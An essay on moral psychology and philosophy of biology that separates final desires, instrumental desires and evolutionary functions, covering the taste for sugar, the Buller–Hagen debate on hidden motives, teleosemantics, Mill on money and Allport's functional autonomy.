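# Evolutionary function and psychological instrumentality in the classification of human values

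## Final desires, instrumental desires and evolutionary functions

People want some things for their own sake and others only for what they lead to. A patient who asks for an injection usually wants the cure, and would drop the request on learning that the syringe held water. Philosophers use this distinction between ends and means to describe a single person's desires. Evolutionary biologists use similar words for a different relation, the one between a trait and its effects over many generations. Ancestors who loved their children kept more of them alive and so left more descendants. Parental love was therefore, loosely speaking, "instrumental" to reproduction, even if no parent ever loved a child for the sake of leaving descendants.

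Instrumental desires are easily confused with evolutionary functions. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on a site for AI alignment research, explains instrumental value with a student who wants good grades in order to get a job. It later lists survival, friendship, social status, love and curiosity as values that were instrumental to the spread of genes and then became human ends. The student wants good grades as a step in a plan, but nobody planned the spread of genes. Yet the entry classes the second case as "subgoal stomp", a term for a subgoal that crowds out the goal behind it, as though our ancestors had once aimed at reproduction and then forgotten that aim. The entry also states plainly that humans do not have genetic fitness as a goal, so the confusion lies in using the word "instrumental" for both cases.

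Describing love and curiosity as leftover means matters because people draw conclusions from it. A sensible person drops a means once it no longer serves its end, so perhaps a clear-thinking person should drop love and curiosity too. Whether that follows depends largely on whether the end was the person's own goal or only the evolutionary function of these desires.

### Means and ends in one person

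Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes the philosophers' distinction between final and instrumental desires as a causal process. A desire and a belief together produce or sustain a second desire, which combines with another belief to produce a third, and so on until the person wants to do something they can do directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example. Someone wants chocolate and believes the supermarket sells it, so they want to get to the supermarket. They believe that driving will get them there, so they want to drive, which makes them want to open the car and so to have the keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they still want chocolate but lose the other desires.

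An *instrumental desire* is a desire a person has because they want something else and believe that this will help them get it. A *final desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, and it does not depend on a belief that its object will lead to something else the person wants. Other writers call final desires terminal, intrinsic or ultimate.

Not every desire can be instrumental. Stich argues that if each desire depended on a further one, the chain would either go on forever or form a circle, so some desires must be final. This argument does not establish how many final desires there are or what they are for. It is therefore compatible with psychological hedonism, the view that there are only two, for pleasure and for the avoidance of pain.

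Stich first describes an ultimate desire as one whose object the agent wants for its own sake, which concerns only the present. His fuller wording also concerns the past, because it counts a desire as ultimate only if practical reasoning neither produced it nor sustains it. A person might begin buying coins as an investment and later want to keep them even if they became worthless. Practical reasoning produced this desire but no longer sustains it, so on a strict reading of the fuller wording it could never become ultimate. The present-tense reading seems better, because what a person wants a thing for and how they came to want it are separate facts, and we need to be able to state both. So "final" describes a desire as it is now, and two further terms describe its history. A *former means* is a final desire that the same person once held as an instrumental desire. An *evolved end* is a final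 desire that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce, without its holder ever wanting its object as a means to reproduction.

### The same split in numbers

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, draws the line more sharply than English does. Each possible outcome *o* carries a utility, U(*o*), a number for how much the agent wants it. An act has no utility of its own. It has an expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act, added up over all the outcomes:

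EU(act) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | act)

Yudkowsky's example is a sister with pneumonia. Let U be 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and suppose she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving penicillin is then worth (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9 and withholding it is worth 0.3, so giving it is better by 0.6.

Now suppose the laboratory finds that her strain of the disease resists penicillin, so that her chance of living is 0.3 with or without the drug. Both acts are then worth 0.3. If she is also allergic, and the drug would cut her chance to 0.1, withholding it is better by 0.2. U(sister lives) is still 1 in both cases. Her sibling still wants her to live just as much, but no longer wants to give the injection, because her chance of living with the drug has changed.

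Other desires can outweigh a final desire. Yudkowsky would not give his sister penicillin if saving her somehow led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, but it would be odd to conclude that he wanted her alive only as a means to the Earth's survival. He can value her life for its own sake and still give more weight to the planet's survival.

In this bare version of the theory, there are no instrumental values because acts lead directly to outcomes. They appear once the agent keeps track of how events cause other events. If some state B tends to bring about C however B itself came about, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming at B. Instrumental value here is only a shortcut in the calculation, and the planner should abandon it wherever the regularity fails. For example, getting into a car usually helps someone go shopping, but not if they get in by ripping the door off with a steam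 shovel.

An ideal agent of this kind has fixed utilities, so it could never come to value a former means as an end. Once B stopped leading to C, the agent would place no value on B. If the coin collector still wants worthless coins, U itself must have changed. People are evidently not built like the ideal agent. Yudkowsky notes that "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give her penicillin" use the same verb and do not feel like different kinds of wanting, and he doubts that the mind stores the full history of how it acquired its values. A means could therefore turn into an end without anyone noticing.

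### What a trait is for

In biology, *fitness* is success in leaving copies of one's genes, including the copies that relatives pass on. Biologists say "inclusive fitness" when they want to stress that relatives' copies count. As Stich points out, an organism can raise its inclusive fitness by having offspring or by helping close kin to have them, so a good deal of helping that harms the helper still raises its inclusive fitness.

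The *evolutionary function* of a trait is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured the trait among ancestors. An organism without a mind can have traits with functions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. They respond mainly to light, but the advantage that explains the behaviour is probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. We can find out what the plankton respond to by shining lamps on them, but to find the function we have to ask what the movement did for earlier plankton.

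The notion of evolutionary function is a little imprecise because effects come in chains, and Okasha allows that picking one link as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Parental care keeps a child fed, which helps the child survive, and the child may later have children of its own. Any of these effects could be called the function of the care, and the choice rarely matters for classifying human values.

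It matters far more that an evolutionary function is not a desire. Biologists often write as if it were, saying that a female rat kills her malformed young because she does not want to waste resources on them, or that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha partly defends this idiom. Most of an organism's traits do contribute to its fitness, and treating the animal as an agent with one goal captures that pattern. But he says the bee does not really want anything, and that careless use of the idiom encourages people to mistake an evolutionary explanation for a psychological one. This mistake is easy to catch with bees, but humans do want things, so a reader who learns that people love their children "in order to" spread their genes can easily think this reveals a hidden motive.

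### Two meanings of "ultimate"

Biologists have a standard distinction that guards against this mistake, though it can cause a mistake of its own. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual definitions. A proximate cause is an immediate, mechanical influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is a historical explanation of why the organism has that trait rather than another, often in terms of natural selection. Mayr's example was bird migration. How a bird times its departure and finds its way is a proximate question, and what advantage migrating gave its ancestors is an ultimate one. Answering one does not answer the other, and Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory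 and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, hold that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both.

Confusingly, philosophers and psychologists who debate whether people are ever truly unselfish also use the word "ultimate", but they mean something else by it. On the standard account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, altruists are sometimes moved by an "ultimate desire" for another person's well-being. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson similarly defines altruism, in *Experimental Tests for the Existence of Altruism* (2023), as a motivational state with "the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare". Both are describing a motive in a living person's mind.

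In Mayr's scheme, an ultimate desire is a proximate cause. If a mother wants her son to be well for its own sake, that desire is part of the mechanism that produces her care today. The ultimate cause, in the biologist's sense, is whatever such desires contributed to her ancestors' reproduction. So "the ultimate reason parents help their children is genetic" and "parents ultimately want their children to be well" can both be true. Stich similarly points out that the evolutionary and psychological notions of altruism are logically independent. A plant with no desires could in principle be altruistic in the biologist's sense, by lowering its own inclusive fitness and raising another's. A parent can also be altruistic in the psychologist's sense while greatly increasing their own inclusive fitness.

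"Ultimate cause" is ambiguous even within biology. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that the term has come to cover both the history of a trait and its adaptive function, and recommends giving it up. The ambiguity matters for human values because many of them have a long history and no obvious function. Laland and colleagues add that separating proximate from ultimate causes works better for bird migration than for many other traits. The peacock's tail evolved through the preferences of peahens, and those preferences evolved along with the tail, so the mate choices of living birds are part of both the evolutionary explanation and the mechanism. Human culture complicates the separation further. Farming changed diets and so favoured genes for digesting starch, and many researchers think that generations of teaching and imitation have shaped norms and institutions by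 a process of their own. A value with no evolutionary function may therefore still be much older than the person who holds it. The distinction between a function and a motive still holds, but these problems make "evolutionary function" a safer phrase than "ultimate cause", and "final desire" a safer one than "ultimate desire".

### Four combinations

We can classify any final desire by whether it served the fitness of the holder's ancestors and whether the holder once wanted the same thing as a means to something else. These two properties are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

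| | Holder never wanted it as a means | Holder once wanted it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Served ancestors' fitness** | Parental love | Social status |
| **Did not serve ancestors' fitness** | Attachment to a childhood tune | Love of coin collecting that began as an investment |

Parental love is the standard example of an evolved end, though its place in the table is open to dispute. A hedonist would say that parents help their children in order to feel good or to stop feeling bad (Stich diagrams several ways this might work), which would make the desire instrumental. Even then, it would be a means to the parent's own comfort, and the hedonist would have no more reason than anyone else to think that parents aim at fitness.

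The coin collector's desire for coins is the clearest example of an instrumental desire that became final. The desire for status seems to belong both with such desires and with evolved values. It appears on the Alignment Forum's list of evolved values, but a young lawyer may seek colleagues' good opinion only to win promotion, and find after retiring that their opinion still matters. It is hard to tell from this example alone whether the lawyer's calculation created the desire or only drew on one that already existed.

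Fondness for the childhood tune belongs to neither class. It did not help anyone's ancestors leave more descendants, and the child who heard the tune in the kitchen was not using it to get anything. But a general tendency to grow attached to familiar things may well have had an evolutionary function, so whether a value has one depends on how finely we describe the value. Whether a value was instrumental is less ambiguous, since the question concerns one person's life, but memory is poor evidence for the answer.

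A *reflection filter* is a procedure that decides which of a person's desires survive when the person is better informed and has thought for longer. A well-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want under such conditions. Someone who uses the claim that most human values began as instrumental leftovers as an input to such a filter may mean that most of them spread because they served fitness, or that most of them began in each person's life as steps towards something else. The first claim is about the top row of the table and the second is about the right-hand column, and only status is in both.

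## Values that served fitness without being wanted as means

Many human values probably belong with parental love in the top row of the table. Whether it makes sense to call them leftover means depends on what exactly an evolved end is. The definition comes to three conditions:

- The person wants its object for its own sake.
- The desire, or an inherited tendency to form it, became common because it served ancestors' fitness.
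- The person has never wanted its object as a means to fitness.

The condition about ancestors requires that a desire caused them to have more children, not just that the two were correlated. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, lists what such a claim implies, using a hypothesis about sexual attraction. For the taste for sugar, ancestors must have differed in how much they liked sweet things, and genes must have caused part of the difference. Those with the stronger liking must have left more offspring because of it, and genes for it must then have become established in the population. A desire that spread by accident fails this condition. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, allow that a series of accidents can spread a useless mutation through a whole species, though they doubt that accidents could produce anything complex.

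A desire can meet the condition even if it does no good today. Symons points out that the taste for sugar is an adaptation (a trait that natural selection shaped for some function) whether or not it still helps anyone reproduce. Counting living people's children can even mislead us about whether a trait is an adaptation. If fever evolved to fight infection, people with the highest fevers might still have fewer children than people who never fell ill.

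The condition mentions an inherited tendency because people usually inherit something broader than the particular desire, as with the childhood tune. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors had no chocolate to want, but they passed on a liking for sweet and fatty food.

### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". A fitness-maximiser would work out which available act would leave the most copies of its genes, and then do it. An adaptation-executer has inherited mechanisms that respond to cues, and it does whatever those mechanisms produce in its present surroundings. They argue that natural selection cannot adjust what an individual does in a particular situation. Selection built the mechanisms that now produce the behaviour over many generations. That behaviour often serves the individual's reproductive needs, but by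 no means always.

The standard example is the taste for sugar, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences). Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and people needed the calories. Those who liked sweet food ate more of it and had more children, and over many generations the liking became universal. The mechanism is a sensor on the tongue connected to brain circuits that make a person want more of whatever they have just eaten. In a rich country today, the same mechanism leads people to eat ice cream, which holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. A person may become overweight and have fewer children as a result.

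Yudkowsky separates the cause of the taste for chocolate (a long history of ancestors who ate and reproduced), its physical structure, its present consequences, and what eating chocolate means to the eater. The history explains why the structure exists, but only the structure is present in the eater's body. The tongue and brain contain no record that sweetness once indicated a scarce resource, so the taste doesn't switch off when sugar becomes harmful.

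People do not lose their taste for sugar when it stops serving their reproduction. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if taste did maximise fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Yudkowsky goes further and claims that nobody deliberately trying to maximise their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. His claim seems too strong, since sharing a cookie with a future spouse might improve a person's chances of having children.

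Smoking is a starker example, because the drugs are new to the people who use them. Symons cites a report on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Some Efe walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and among Efe men wealth is associated with having wives. A biologist who expects people to maximise fitness has to look for a hidden benefit. Symons sees no reason to expect one, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved without them.

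Adaptation-executers can still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides think that some of our mechanisms probably do pursue goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but never "have as many offspring as possible". A parent may plan ingeniously to keep a child safe without wanting that safety as a means to having more descendants. They therefore reject the question "How is Susan increasing her fitness by salting her eggs?" They would ask what mechanism, if any, gives Susan a liking for salt, and how that mechanism matched the need for salt and the chances of finding it during the Pleistocene, the epoch in which our species evolved.

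The evolutionary biologist Austin Hughes rejected this view in 1987. He argued that past advantages are weak explanations of present behaviour, and that biologists should explain widespread behaviour by what it contributes to fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides answer in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that present effects cannot have caused mechanisms that already existed. Behaviour that still serves fitness does so because present conditions happen to resemble past ones. They are surely right about the order of causes. Hughes's complaint has more force as a point about evidence, since we can observe what people do now but have to infer what their ancestors gained from it.

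Tooby and Cosmides also offer an explanation for why people confuse selection with motivation. Selection keeps what works and discards what does not, which can look like steering towards a goal. Because some brain mechanisms do steer towards goals, people are tempted to treat the two as a single process and conclude that the "goal" of evolution is the organism's own goal.

### Two senses of "in order to"

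Buller (1999), in *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, traces the same confusion to the ambiguous phrase "in order to". "I went to the freezer in order to get the ice cream" gives a motive, meaning roughly that a representation of getting the ice cream was among the causes of my going to the freezer. "The male lion killed the cubs in order to bring their mother into oestrus" gives a function, which the lion need not have in mind. It means that killing cubs helped ancestral males to reproduce because it made the mother fertile again, so that the killer could mate with her.

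The phrase "in order to" also links goals into chains. In "I went to the freezer in order to get the ice cream in order ...", every link is a motive. In "The lion killed the cubs in order to bring their mother into oestrus in order to mate with her", every link is a function. A chain can also switch from motives to functions partway through. Suppose someone says that a woman began an affair in order to be with a man she desired, in order to get better genes for her children. Being with him was her motive, but getting better genes can at most be the function of her desire. If we read the whole chain as a list of motives, better genes appear to be what she was really after. She would sincerely deny this, so we conclude that the motive is unconscious, and our explanation then includes a motive that nobody had. Buller quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin's 1973 remark that "motives have been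 confused with functions".

Buller accepts that much of the mind is unconscious. The brain works out distances from two flat images without our knowing how, and hormones affect desire. These explanations describe what produces ordinary motives without replacing those motives with others. Attributing a hidden motive to someone, by contrast, disputes the motive they report. If we say that Pat is jealous without realising it, we are saying that Pat is wrong about why Pat acts. Buller objects only to inferring such hidden motives from evolutionary functions. Kidneys help us to survive without secretly aiming at survival, and he sees no more reason to attribute that aim to desires.

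In *Response to Buller*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen reprinted Buller's essay online with his own comments between the paragraphs. Hagen accepts that it is an error to infer a motive from an evolutionary function, and that some prominent evolutionists have done so. He denies that most evolutionary psychologists make this error, and he thinks Buller attributed claims about hidden motives to opponents who had not made them.

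**Extra-pair desire.** The biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis reported in 1995 that women were more likely to have sex outside their main relationship around ovulation. They interpreted the woman's desire as the conscious sign of an unconscious motive to get better genes than her partner's. Buller replies that she is motivated only by desire for her lover. The evolutionary account, if true, explains only why such desires spread among our ancestors. Hagen concedes that Baker and Bellis were wrong on this point, but calls it a throwaway comment that is easy to fix. In his view, the woman wants an attractive man, and her brain judges attractiveness partly by measuring how symmetrical his body is. She is unaware of the measuring, but that does not mean she unconsciously wants good genes.

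**Jealousy.** Buller imagines two dispositions among our ancestors. Jealous people suffer at signs that a partner may be unfaithful and act to keep the partner, while indifferent people do not care. If jealous people kept their partners more often and so left more children, we can say that people are jealous "in order to" protect their reproductive interests, as long as we mean the function. Hagen would name a nearer function, keeping a mate. His better objection involves three men who explain their anger differently. One says that women should not be out at night, another that his partner had promised to cook dinner, and the third that he was jealous of her friend. All three may be jealous, though only one says so. Crediting any of them with an unconscious wish for fitness would be nonsense, but unconscious jealousy is quite possible.

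The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson compared infanticide across cultures in *Homicide* (1988). They found that parents who killed infants almost always did so in circumstances where it would have raised the parents' fitness, such as when the child was unlikely to survive. The one clear exception they reported was among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, who forbade a woman to have sex from the discovery of a pregnancy until she had weaned the child. Some young couples killed their infants so that they could resume sex sooner. Daly and Wilson thought this inconsistent with the predictions of evolutionary theory. Buller argues that the couples' behavior is paradoxical only if people want sex for the sake of reproduction. If they want it for its own sake, it is no surprise that they sometimes pursue it in ways that reduce their reproduction.

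Hagen thinks Buller has answered the wrong question, since everyone agrees that sexual desire can sometimes reduce fitness. He wants to know why it outweighed parental love, when selection should have favoured parents whose love for their child was stronger than their sexual desire. This seems a fair question, and it doesn't assume that either desire is a means to anything. But Buller is also right that the case is less paradoxical than Daly and Wilson made it seem, because a handful of couples does not refute a theory about what worked on average.

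Buller also argues from behaviour that people are clever, so if they had unconscious motives to reproduce, they ought to be better at it. Men would "accidentally" slip out of condoms more often, and women would forget more of their pills. One could reply that the motive belongs to a narrow mechanism that does not detect contraceptives. Buller answers that selection would then have favoured a mind that used general reasoning whenever the narrow mechanism kept failing. Hagen rejects this because he holds that every adaptation is specialised and that evolution could not produce a general-purpose one. That dispute about the structure of the mind remains open, but the evidence from contraception does not depend on it. The simplest explanation is still that most people who use contraceptives have no hidden wish for them to fail.

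Buller and Hagen both hold that people do not pursue fitness, consciously or otherwise, and that a desire's function does not reveal a second desire behind it. They differ on whether evolutionary thinking can teach us anything about the mind. Buller thinks it explains only how our familiar motives helped our ancestors. Hagen replies that it can suggest what to look for, such as the measuring of symmetry, or a feeling that a culture has no word for. As a comparison, he notes that speakers of a language with words only for black and white can still tell red from green in experiments. Hagen seems right, provided that we use evolutionary function only as a source of hypotheses and require independent evidence that people have the motive.

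### Why an evolved end is not an instrumental desire

This gives us an argument that evolved ends never were means in the psychological sense:

1. A desire is instrumental only if the person represents some further end and believes that getting what they desire will help to bring it about.
2. Our ancestors' desires for sex and for children did not depend on their representing fitness.
3. So those desires were not instrumental desires aimed at fitness.

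By definition, an instrumental desire requires a represented end, but this requirement must not be too strict. Okasha notes that representations need not be conscious, and that cognitive scientists attribute them to parts of the brain as well as to whole organisms. So if our ancestors had unconsciously represented fitness and desired sex as a means to it, their desire would have been instrumental.

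In *Evolutionary Psychology*, another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses Stalin to illustrate what an unconscious motive would involve. Stalin may have sincerely believed that he was working for the good of humanity, but if power corrupted him anyway, something in his brain must have responded to gains and losses of power. An unconscious motive is a brain state, so in principle someone could find it by examining the brain. No brain scan could find the evolutionary cause of a desire, which is a pattern of births and deaths among ancestors. An unconscious desire for fitness would therefore require something in the brain that tracked fitness, or at least a rough proxy such as the number of surviving relatives.

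Behaviour that serves fitness well is poor evidence that the animal wanted it as a means. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey and appear to survey the route before they set off. Experiments showed that they do not plan, but follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which happens to lead them along the most direct path.

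The arguments that our ancestors did not desire sex or children as a means to fitness vary in strength. Yudkowsky observes that no human brain explicitly represented inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, but a person can want many descendants without knowing any genetics. Tooby and Cosmides claim that a goal such as "maximise your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, though they acknowledge that some biologists hold somewhat contrary views. Hagen argues that it is impossible because an organism's fitness depends on the future, so nothing can compute it in the present. But an animal could in principle aim at estimated fitness, just as an investor can aim at estimated profits. Hagen's point does suggest that fitness would be very hard to estimate, and that a desire for something close at hand, such as sex or an infant's safety, would have been a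 much easier way to get similar results.

The best evidence comes from cases where people can have sex without reproducing, or reproduce without having sex. In the penicillin example, the wish to give the injection disappears once the drug no longer helps. People who use contraception, by contrast, deliberately prevent sex from leading to children and still want sex. The psychologist David Buss asked why, if men aimed at fitness, they were not all queuing to donate to sperm banks. These observations concern living people, so they are evidence about our ancestors only if both inherited much the same mechanisms, which seems a safe assumption given how recent reliable contraception is.

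The desire for children is more complicated. Many ancestors surely wanted children partly as a means, to work the land or look after them in old age, but the end was help, not fitness. Some rulers wanted as many heirs as possible, which is closer to wanting fitness. Today a biologist who understood the theory could even donate sperm to spread his genes. So it would be rash to claim that nobody has ever wanted sex or children for something like fitness. But a person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means, and the first desire would survive the loss of the second. The argument requires only that the general human desires for sex and children did not depend on such calculations, even if a few individuals did calculate.

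These desires could still have been means to something other than fitness, such as pleasure, as hedonists claim. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson have argued about whether selection would favour parents who cared for their children only as a means to such an end. We therefore need separate evidence that parents want their children's good for its own sake before we can call parental love an evolved end.

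### Does selection decide what a desire is for?

The argument assumes that we can say what a desire is for without mentioning its evolutionary function. Some philosophers would deny this. They want to know what makes a desire for chocolate about chocolate. Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic representation*, lists three things a scientific answer might appeal to: what caused this particular thought, what reliably causes thoughts of this type, and what purpose thoughts of this type have. Theories that appeal to purpose are called *teleosemantics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their defenders usually identify the purpose of a mental state with whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, defends a detailed theory of this kind. Millikan, in *On the Rumored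 Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, similarly says that a biological mechanism functions properly when it does what selection favoured it for doing.

This view threatens the distinction between what a desire evolved to do and what it is a desire for. Suppose a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Selection favoured the desire for sex because it produced offspring. So perhaps the desire for sex is a desire for offspring, or even for fitness, whatever the person who has it may think.

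One problem with this inference is that it would give very different desires the same content. Every adaptation contributed to fitness, so if we always followed the chain of effects to its end, the desires for sex, warmth and sugar would all be desires for the same thing. To distinguish them, a theory of content has to identify what each desire is for with an earlier effect that is specific to that desire. Teleosemantics already does this for animal signals. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. All three calls help the monkeys survive, but Papineau takes each to represent the circumstance in which the response to it would be appropriate (a leopard, an eagle and a snake respectively), rather than "danger to survival". By the same reasoning, a desire that guides people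 towards sex is a desire for sex.

Okasha points out that we choose partly by convention which link in a chain of effects to call the function, and this leads to a similar result. Sex was one of the effects that explain why selection favoured sexual desire, so a selection-based theory can count sex as the desire's function.

Millikan's own commitments also count against the threatening version. She holds that the function of an explicit purpose or intention coincides with its explicit content. If I consciously intend to fetch ice cream, then on her theory the function of that intention is to get me ice cream. She applies her notion of function to learned and reasoned behaviour as well as to instincts, so the function of a desire need not come from the history of genes. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan argues that what something was selected for is often vague, but only locally.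 We may be unable to say whether a craving is for sugar or for a sweet taste, and so whether an artificial sweetener gives the person what they wanted. But that uncertainty does not extend to whether the craving is a desire for grandchildren.

More radically, Millikan rejects any principled line between a person's "real" purposes and merely biological ones, according to Metapsychology's *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of one of her books. The intention not to blink has a purpose, and so does the reflex that makes us blink. On this view, an evolutionary function is more than a figure of speech. But even if both count as purposes in one sense of the word, the reflex's purpose can differ from what the person is trying to do. Someone at the optician's may be trying hard not to blink while the reflex closes their eye.

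Even if all these replies fail and the desire for sex does have offspring as its object, it would not be an instrumental desire, because an instrumental desire depends on another desire and a belief that connects the two. In that case, there is only one desire, and people have misdescribed its object. Selection-based theories could therefore change our view of what an evolved desire is a desire for without showing that the desire is instrumental.

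### Sorting motives by their functions

Psychologists who list basic human motives have to decide whether to sort them by function or by what people want. In 1943 Abraham Maslow ranked human needs in a pyramid, from bodily needs at the bottom to self-actualisation, the fulfilment of one's own potential, at the top. In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) revised the pyramid on evolutionary lines, keeping the hierarchy and several of Maslow's needs, including safety (as self-protection) and esteem (as status). They also distinguished three questions that they think Maslow often conflated: what evolutionary function a motive has, how it develops over a person's life, and which motives take priority in the mind.

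Self-actualisation lost its place in the new pyramid. *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), one of the published commentaries, welcomes the evolutionary approach but calls it premature to reduce this need to others associated with status and reproduction. A cellist might practise for hours and never perform because she wants to play well and does not care who knows it. The drive to master difficult skills may have spread because skilled ancestors gained status. If so, her drive belongs under status in a list of functions, but not in a list of what people want. Dropping self-actualisation is reasonable if the pyramid sorts functions. If it is also meant to list human motives, a claim about function is not enough, and we need evidence about what people like the cellist want.

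Kesebir, Graham and Oishi (2010), in *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered*, welcome an evolutionary theory of needs but object that this one is "mammalcentric" and overlooks what Maslow thought was unique to human beings. They argue that culture shapes motivation over the history of the species, over the life of the individual, and from moment to moment. They would rather start from culture–gene coevolution, in which customs affect which genes do well and genes affect which customs people adopt. Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010) reply for the original team in *Pyramid Power*, emphasizing what follows logically from an evolutionary analysis of needs.

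This objection mainly affects the condition about ancestors. A wish to be holy may have spread entirely by teaching, in which case it is not an evolved end, however deeply a person holds it. But a wish to fit in with local norms may be an evolved end, because once human groups had norms and punished people who broke them, genes that made people care about fitting in could have spread. Most other mammals lack this wish, so a list of evolved ends that included only those we share with other mammals would probably be too short.

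## Desires held as means that came to be valued for themselves

To find out whether the wish to fit in is an evolved end, we have to ask what it did for people who died long ago. To find out whether a desire is a former means, we only have to look at the life of the person who has it. A boy may practise the violin because his teacher scolds him when he doesn't. Forty years later the teacher is dead, and he still feels restless on any holiday without the instrument. His love of playing is a former means if it meets three conditions:

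- At one time, he wanted to play solely because he believed that it would help him get something else.
- That belief no longer sustains the desire.
- The desire remains.

The word "solely" comes from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose definitions Brunero (2002) quotes in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*. Because of this word, a person can have a final desire for something they know is useful, as long as its usefulness is not their only reason for wanting it.

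The violinist can meet the condition about belief while still believing that practice pleases teachers, provided his desire to practice no longer depends on that belief or on another belief about what practice achieves. A man who joined a golf club to meet clients, and keeps going after he retires because it gets him out of the house, does not meet the condition. His original reason is gone, but golf is still a means to something else.

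### What looks like a former means

Some means look like ends because the person has forgotten why they wanted them. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime. It may take them a moment to notice that they want less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Yudkowsky thinks we can often trace such connections by asking what we would want if the facts were different. If the person would stop wanting a ban once convinced that it would increase crime, they want it as a means. He warns, however, that the method is full of pitfalls.

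Habit can keep people doing something after they have stopped desiring it. A widower, for example, may go on setting two places at the table without wanting the second one there. John Stuart Mill observes in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that we may will from habit what we no longer desire. Experimenters therefore test for habit by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether an animal still works for it.

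A person can also want something both as a means and as an end. A nurse may like her work and need the wages. By Sober and Wilson's definition, her desire to work is already final, because she does not want the work solely for the money. It is a former means only if she took the job just for the wages and came to like the work later, rather than liking it from her first day. It can be a former means even though she still needs to be paid. Resigning if the wages stopped would not show that she had never cared about nursing, because she might have to resign anyway.

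### Mill on money and virtue

Mill needed to explain how means become ends because some people desire virtue and money for their own sake, which threatened his theory. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.

Mill uses association to explain how people come to value a means for itself. Money, he says, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and it is worth only what it will buy. But because money helps people satisfy nearly all their other wishes, they come to associate it with those satisfactions and eventually want the money itself. The desire to possess it can then become stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for what it might buy fade. Mill gives the same explanation for virtue, which people at first wanted only because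 it brought pleasure and, especially, protected them from pain. He treats power and fame differently because they seem to give some pleasure immediately, so a person may never have wanted them solely as means.

The idea was older than Mill. In 1731 the clergyman John Gay used the association of ideas to explain moral approval and the love of money, and in 1749 the physician David Hartley built a general theory of the mind on association.

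Mill tried to defend his hedonism by saying that money, once a person wants it for itself, has become part of that person's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) called *Hedonism*, found a "naked and glaring contradiction" in this, because if people want money for itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they want. Mill could answer that the money-lover wants the pleasure of owning money, but then money is still a means to pleasure. Moore seems to be right, but we can accept what Mill observed about money without accepting that people desire only happiness.

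More seriously, association predicts too much. A shopper opens the car door on every trip to the supermarket, but as Yudkowsky remarks, people do not spend all day opening car doors. Most means never come to be valued for themselves, and a good account should explain which ones do.

### Allport's functional autonomy

The best-known name for this change is "functional autonomy," from the psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). Allport was arguing against colleagues who traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for instance, derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care from a single parental instinct. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but continue without them. Any remaining bond, he wrote, "is historical, not functional," just as a tree grows from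 a seed but no longer feeds on it.

He adapted the mechanism from Robert Woodworth, who described it in 1918. A drive such as hunger sets off a chain of preparatory acts. At first, each act matters only as a step towards food. With time and practice, the person begins to want to do some of these acts for their own sake and feels a tension unrelated to hunger.

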